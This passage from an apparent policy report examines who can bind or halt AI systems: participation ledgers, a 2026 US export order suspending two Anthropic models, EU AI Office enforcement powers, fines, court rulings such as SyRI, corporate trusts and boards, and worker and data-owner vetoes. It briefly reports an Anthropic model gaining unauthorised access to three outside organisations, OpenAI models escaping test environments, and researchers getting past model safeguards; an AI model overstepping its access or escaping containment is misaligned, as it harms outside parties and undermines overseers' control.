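3. **Test.** They write a test that anybody with access can repeat, such as a set of prompts and a scoring guide for wheelchair paths. They run it before and after the change.
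4. **Later versions.** They run the test again whenever they update the system. If a new version leaves out the paths, the test fails.
5. **Voucher.** An authorised community representative can then ask the city to pause the image generator until the developers have fixed it.

Contributors could also earn credits when their tests catch later faults, and an organisation might convert these credits into payment. The log would be append-only, meaning people could add entries but not secretly rewrite old ones.

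The repeatable test is the most useful part of this design. In Spain a municipality could start a project and later abandon it, and a company can fix a model and later undo the fix by accident. A test that runs on every version of the model would catch the lost fix. It would also replace arguments about whether a proposal counts as "partly implemented" with a measurement, at least for requests that people can turn into tests.

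Mushkani looked for such records in the public documents of four participatory urban AI projects. Three gave partial information about the links between what participants contributed and what the developers changed, and one gave none. Mushkani has checked that the ledger's format can hold sample entries, but nobody has used it in a working public system.

The most serious objection is that a ledger will be biased towards whatever is easy to record, which is an example of the legibility trap. "The pictures leave out wheelchair paths" can easily be turned into a test, but "The city should not use AI to plan our square" cannot, because no change to the image generator would resolve it. The credits might strengthen this bias, since they reward contributions that detect measurable faults. Participants who wanted to be paid would learn to report missing paths instead of objecting to the use of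 AI.

The design partly addresses this. The ledger accepts incident reports and the reasons people gave in discussions, and its tests can use human ratings as well as numbers. It could store the objection to using AI at all as a contribution, but its seven main types of entry do not include a reasoned refusal, so the objection might not be linked to anything. One more type of entry would help by requiring the city to mark each contribution as adopted, changed or refused, with a reason and a date. Anybody could then list the contributions the city had not answered.

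Another weakness, which Mushkani acknowledges, is that the ledger does not establish what caused a change. It records which contributions the developers claim to have acted on. In the example of the two panels, the city could link all 65 of the changes it had already planned to the first panel's proposals, and the ledger would list 70 changes under that panel instead of 5. The city could prevent this by logging its own plans before consulting anybody. Mushkani also warns of "performative compliance", in which an organisation fills in the fields without sharing any power.

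The vouchers come closest to binding control, but the ledger can only record a representative's request to pause a system. Whether the system stops depends on the city's own release rules or on a contract that obliges the supplier to comply.

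## Binding orders from governments and courts

A government or a court can order a system to stop and can punish anyone who ignores the order, unlike the holder of one of Mushkani's vouchers. In June 2026 the US government used this kind of power on two of the world's most capable AI models.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

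Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

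Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

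At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off all users, including Americans.

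Company staff met officials almost every day after that. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

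### What the order changed

The order affected some of the points at which a system can change and left others alone.

| Point of change | Result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests, aimed at the reported weakness |
| Access | The government will get earlier access to some future models and to their safeguards |
| Release and withdrawal | The public lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, then got it back |
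| Training data, written rules and system prompt | Anthropic announced no change |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to provide the government with staff, computing power and quick warnings about serious new weaknesses.

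The order probably led Anthropic to add the new classifier, or at least determined its timing and strictness. The company considered the weakness minor and had reason to avoid frustrating its customers with more false alarms. The evidence is stronger if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to fix the problem, because it would then have done under a binding order what it had declined to do when asked. But the two sides dispute what happened before the letter, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to lift the restrictions.

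It is unclear how much removing the model improved safety. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do what the Amazon report described, and those models stayed on the market. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the public had to lose access to the model. But this account comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it.

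### Objections to the order, and the government's case

Just Security criticized the government in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) for not publishing the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Outsiders could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

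Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they need not approve an "is-informed" letter, by which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence.

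Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order. He relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology at risk of reaching military intelligence in particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second an odd basis for an order that applied to every foreign national, Canadians as well as Russians.

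The deeper legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said in three opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

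The government can reply that access may eventually transfer much of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code but not the finished program. Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's outputs might count as controlled technology, and called the legal framework at least plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the point.

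Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But this evidence is circumstantial. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, though it did not issue an order as it had with Anthropic.

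The government's case rests on the danger and the need for speed. Sacks described the weakness as one that could put a working cyber weapon in users' hands, and the order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler said the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Mayer Brown, though critical of the order's reach, accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for the fear of foreign misuse. An is-informed letter also takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that an ordinary rule requires. Officials could not have described the weakness in full without helping attackers, although this is a poor reason to hide the legal basis.

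The order shows that binding control can exist without transparency or consultation. Officials had tested the model and had the authority to stop it. Anthropic got a hearing only after the shutdown. Its customers, and other companies that might receive such an order, got neither a hearing nor an explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after release. Few critics opposed government vetoes altogether. Even Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and open process.

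### The unpublished review framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI directing officials to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order includes a provision that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 soon raised doubts about how voluntary such a scheme might be in practice. On 26 June the company gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the message and adds that, according to Axios, the administration approved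 a broad launch in July.

Altman's message is unusually good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's behavior, because he says in it what the company would otherwise have done. No law obliged OpenAI to accept the request, but it seems to have done so because it anticipated the reaction to a refusal. It had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary route.

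The administration finished the framework in early August, presented it to a handful of large companies and kept the text private. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either term. A mixed group of officials will carry out the reviews. During a review, the company's own staff may have only limited access to the model, which would restrict internal use, something most other rules do not do. The framework apparently excludes models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

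Small developers fear that customers will come to prefer government-approved models. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules for protecting the public do not work if only tech companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said officials were building a licensing regime in secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress pointed out that secret criteria would let a president hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

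On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

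### What the EU can order

The European Union has taken the opposite order, publishing its powers first and so far using little force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four relevant articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
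|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers from 24 August, and later to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents with their agents |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, apart from a public warning |
| 101 | Impose a fine | None |

The European Commission describes informal talks on compliance as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases that talks cannot resolve. Before issuing an order under Article 93, it usually holds another structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Anthropic had no such stage in June. The EU procedure gives a developer much more chance to correct a regulator's mistake, but it also leaves a dangerous model on the market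 for longer.

The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after the powers began, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they were less simple than the heading implied. They went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in contact, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient and sent them requests too. Those requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such events.

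A request like this is still a form of information access, but it is stronger than a disclosure law because the Commission chooses the questions and can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. A company that replied mostly with public material, as California alleges OpenAI did in response to the state's subpoenas, would risk a fine for the answer itself.

The public does not see the answers. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", in which an expert body examines trade secrets on everybody's behalf and keeps them confidential. Söderlund was writing about the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the idea also applies to models. Qualified transparency removes a company's best argument against disclosure, but it also makes the public depend on how competent and determined the expert body is.

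Competent oversight requires enough staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned budget and staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Commission has ample formal authority over a few very well-informed companies, but few staff to turn it into real authority.

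On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in response to a question about OpenAI's agents that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. A threat of this kind can work without an order, as it did on OpenAI in June, but that threat came from the government in Washington, which had just carried one out.

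### When a fine is large enough

Economists who study law enforcement often treat a company's decision to obey as a comparison of costs. A company complies if:

**p × F + L > G**

Here *p* is the probability of a penalty, *F* is its size, *L* is the other losses the company expects from breaking the rule, such as lost customers, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking it.

A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion can gain $50 million by skipping a compulsory safety test and releasing a model a month early. It estimates a 20% chance of a penalty and $5 million in other expected losses.

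With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, the left side is 0.2 × $1 million + $5 million = $5.2 million, so the developer skips the test. Better enforcement would hardly help, because even if the fine were certain, the total would rise only to $6 million. Unless the state can count many separate violations, nearly all the deterrence has to come from *L*.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For this developer 3% is $600 million, so the left side becomes 0.2 × $600 million + $5 million = $125 million, and the developer runs the test.

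| Fine | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of breaking the rule | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $5.2 million | No |
| $1 million | 100% | $6 million | No |
| $600 million (3% of turnover) | 20% | $125 million | Yes |
| $600 million (3% of turnover) | 5% | $35 million | No |
| $60 million (0.3% of turnover) | 20% | $17 million | No |

The last two rows show how even a large fine can fail to secure compliance. At the full 3%, the developer complies only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 7.5%, because ($50 million − $5 million) / $600 million = 0.075. A regulator with too few investigators might not make a penalty even that likely. The 3% is also a maximum, and if the developer expects the Commission to impose only a tenth of it, the test is again not worth its cost.

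One lasting advantage of tying a fine to turnover is that the fine grows with the company, as the gain from breaking a rule usually does, while a fixed sum matters less every year.

The threat of a model's withdrawal is part of *L* in the formula. If the developer also sees a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in European sales to a withdrawal order, its expected losses rise by $50 million. This raises the fourth row from $35 million to $85 million, so the developer now complies. For a company that sells one main product, the threat to that product may well matter more than the fine. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, though it called the order a misunderstanding. Its managers would have faced criminal penalties if they had refused.

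The formula leaves out the harm to other people. A company that expects a small fine will make the same decision whether the skipped test would have caught a spelling error or a way to build a weapon. A fine also comes after the harm, so it is little use against an irreversible disaster. Managers rarely know *p*, so a single prominent case can change their behaviour far more than its effect on the true odds justifies.

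### Why public agencies cancel systems

Governments also run their own AI systems, and most of those that end do so without an order to a company. In 2022 the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University published *Automating Public Services*, a study by Joanna Redden and colleagues of 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The systems came from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and many dealt with welfare, policing or child protection.

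The researchers counted the reasons for each cancellation, and one system could have several. The leading reasons included an agency's own doubts about whether the system worked, protest or criticism from civil society groups, critical press coverage, and legal action. Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check after a disappointing pilot fits the first of these.

This count makes courts look like one pressure among several, but it understates their influence because it can miss cases that end before a ruling. In 2020 the British Home Office agreed to stop using a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners had gone to court but before any judge had ruled. The prospect of a binding judgment seems to have persuaded the department to stop, but a department that retreats in this way can still describe the decision as its own.

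The study also includes only systems that stopped, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. If campaigners protested against 20 of them, this could mean that protest nearly always works or that it fails nine times in ten, depending on how many other systems continued despite protests.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case about SyRI (System Risk Indication) shows what a court can do when it does rule. The system combined records such as work, benefits, tax and housing data to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. They did not tell the people it flagged, and they kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it.

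A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers, sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. It declared the legislation non-binding, the government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

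The judges never saw SyRI's risk model either, and they ruled against the system mainly because of the secrecy that had protected it from critics. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's example of a harmful project, they refused approval to a party that would not prove its case.

The ruling was binding, but it only vetoed one piece of legislation and left the state free to write another. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a wider law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, despite objections from opponents who had nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

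### A suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop further development of the most advanced models. This is the most ambitious request to a court so far. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

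Those warnings make the claim harder to dismiss as alarmism, but the plaintiffs still face major obstacles. SyRI's opponents challenged one system under one law, and the court could end it by setting that law aside. A judge in San Francisco would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, which work on them must stop and who would check compliance. California's legislature has also chosen to regulate these companies through disclosure, so the companies can argue that a court should not impose a ban that lawmakers declined to write. An order would also bind only the defendants, leaving developers elsewhere free to continue.

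The suit could matter even if the companies win. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and a company that refused would face penalties from the court.

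## Vetoes held by boards, workers and data owners

Some binding rights over AI systems belong to private bodies. A trust may choose a company's directors, a works council may keep new software out of an office, and the holder of a set of recordings may refuse to license them. These bodies can act before any regulator gets involved, although most need a court to enforce their rights if the other side doesn't comply.

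### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. In 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that earns no profits but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the number of board seats the Trust fills would increase over time.

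Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the board's seven members. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders choose all three. The Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats, and without it can fill only three, one short of a majority.

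The Trust cannot itself stop the release of a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has no vote on general shareholder matters, and its role beyond choosing directors is to advise the board and management. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to stop it, or replace them with people who would.

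The Trust can lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the share sale, notes that a director in one of the Trust's seats resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still vacant in early October. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so management would have won a 3–3 vote. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

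Shareholders may also be able to override the Trust. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, according to an academic paper described by Fortune (2026). AI Lab Watch had complained that the details were unpublished and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them.

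The balance of power could later shift towards the Trust. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would depend heavily on company staff for the information that turns formal authority into real authority.

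The Trust has used its right to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director, or of its directors overruling management on a model. Managers may have dropped plans they expected those directors to reject, but nobody has published evidence of this.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The board had the right to do this. Investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission.

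More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned five days after his removal. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

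The directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop the staff from leaving. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the non-profit would have kept control of a company that could no longer build much, and the same research would probably have continued at Microsoft without a non-profit board in control. The directors therefore had to choose between reversing their decision and losing most of what they controlled.

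However, the crisis was a poor test of a safety veto. The directors gave employees almost no explanation, and a law firm's review later concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more of its staff. A month's delay would also be a smaller demand than the dismissal, and few engineers would resign over it.

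### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this narrower power. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, still under the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments, several of which concern the committee. Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel led by computer scientist Zico Kolter, who said its concerns ranged well beyond existential risk.

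Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) contain these main terms:

- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not investors' returns.
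- The committee belongs to the non-profit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

California's memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Disputes over the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. These terms give the committee more power than the board committees in the White House accord, which need only review compliance. The committee can also require more than OpenAI's published framework does, whereas California's SB 53 only holds a company to what it has written.

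Critics doubted that the power would be used. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence in a 2026 trial, where he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

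Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony is good evidence that the committee influenced the timing of releases, since it asked for delays and got them. But Kolter gave no details of the models or the reasons for the delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed anything during them or released the same models later.

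The coalition also found signs of weakness. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the non-profit voted on removing the company's directors, nearly all its own directors would be voting on themselves. The agreements require a second director who serves only the non-profit by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet named one.

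It is also unclear how much the committee is told. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after its evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The available evidence does not show that the committee caused this pause.

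A committee can block only what is brought before it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. She said he was not telling the truth. That board was a different body, but managers could bypass any veto in the same way.

### Works councils and the right to be informed

An OECD survey cited in IPS Journal found that an average of 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used software to manage workers. Workers in Germany can often block such software, while Spain's law on algorithms entitles them mainly to an explanation.

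German employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to cover any equipment capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied this interpretation even to attendance records kept in Excel.

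The procedure works as follows.

1. The employer tells the council about the planned system. If the system uses AI, the law since 2021 treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays.
2. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, which might ban the use of individual performance scores in dismissals.
3. If they cannot agree, either side can call a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.
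4. The committee's decision replaces the agreement and binds both sides.
5. If the employer switches the system on without an agreement or decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

This right is weaker than an absolute veto because the chair can side with the employer, but broader because the council can also bargain over how the system will work. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that a blood donation service needed its works council's consent to let visitors post on its Facebook page, because donors could criticise individual staff in their posts.

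The right covers the monitoring of employees, not AI in general. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. Works councils cover fewer than half of Germany's private-sector workers, and many of the others have no council because nobody has organised an election.

In 2021, a decree on delivery riders amended Spain's Workers' Statute to cover algorithms. Companies of every kind must tell the works council about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment. A separate part of the statute lets the council give an opinion before the employer introduces a new system for organising or controlling work, but the employer can proceed even if the council objects.

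| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | Equipment that can monitor employees | An algorithm that affects working conditions or jobs |
| What workers receive | A say in whether and how the employer uses it | An explanation, and in some cases a chance to comment |
| If workers object | The employer must wait for an agreement or a binding decision | The employer may proceed |

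Information can still give workers grounds for a lawsuit. In 2020 a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminatory, because riders who cancelled a shift late could lose access to the best slots even if they were ill or on strike. But riders may lose income while a case is in court, so the *IPS Journal* article argues for protecting workers while someone reviews a disputed decision.

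### Collective agreements on AI

Unions can win similar rights by contract. The best-known example is the contract that ended a 148-day strike by American film and television writers in 2023. Studios could not treat AI-written text as a writer's work, so using AI for a first draft would not reduce the human writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

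The contract gave writers a veto over some uses of AI in their own work. It did not ban studios from using AI or settle whether they could train models on old scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful.

Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and ratified a contract a year later. The contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of their voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so a company cannot replace strikers with their replicas.

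There is little public evidence on whether studios obey the writers' contract. A writer who receives an outline may not be able to tell that AI produced it, so the studio's duty to disclose is hard to enforce.

Politico's 2024 agreement with its journalists required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico nevertheless published automated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers an AI report builder. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the agreement. The journalists could enforce the agreement, but the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

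### What co-determination changes

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a different German right, under which workers elect a third of a company's supervisory board. A reform abolished this right in stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it in older ones. This let the researchers compare otherwise similar companies founded shortly before and after the cut-off.

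In the study, companies with worker directors had more capital and outsourced less. Economists had often predicted the opposite, that owners would invest less if workers had more power, for fear that workers would demand a share of the returns. Wages were no higher than at similar firms, and there was no clear effect on profits.

A wider review by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), found that codetermination had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One explanation it gives is that the laws give workers little authority. Workers with a third of the seats can be outvoted. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers have half the seats, shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote.

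These findings suggest that giving workers a voice has little economic cost, but also that workers gain little from it. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the 1994 reform concerned minority seats on a board, whereas a works council can hold up a particular piece of software. A study could compare similar monitoring systems in workplaces with and without councils, and record which features employers dropped.

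### Te Hiku Media's language data

A data owner can refuse to supply what a developer needs. Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster run by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software.

Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Anyone who wants the data must ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku can refuse, and did so when the American company Lionbridge offered to pay for Māori speech data.

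Te Hiku's refusal mattered because labelled Māori speech was scarce. Without its recordings, a developer would have had to find other speakers or build a worse product. A single English-language newspaper that refuses a developer has almost no influence over the model, because the developer can train on many others.

However, a licence binds only those who accept it. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The accompanying paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. The paper did not identify the recordings, so outsiders could not tell whether they included any of Te Hiku's broadcasts.

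Once somebody has copied a recording, Te Hiku can ask for its deletion or sue under copyright law. To win in court, it would have to prove the copying and show that the law forbids that use. Even then, deleting the file would not remove its effect from a model already trained on it. In a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated copies of books but did not have to destroy its models. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures.

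Te Hiku therefore has the most control over recordings that it has never put online. It can keep these on its own servers and let outsiders use them only under contract. But withholding recordings conflicts with its purpose as a broadcaster, which is to let people hear the language, and strangers can copy anything it broadcasts publicly.

### Delay, insiders and people without a vote

The objection that vetoes slow down useful systems has some support. A 2019 study by Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall. But councils were associated with more of it where many jobs were physically demanding, which suggests that workers welcome technology that reduces physical strain. The study compared existing workplaces, so other differences between them may explain part of both results.

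Delay is harmful if the system would have prevented accidents or found tumours. One remedy is a deadline. A German works council has one week to object to an individual hire, and silence counts as consent. The law sets no such limit for monitoring technology, although it could. A deadline would be fair only if the council received enough information when the period began.

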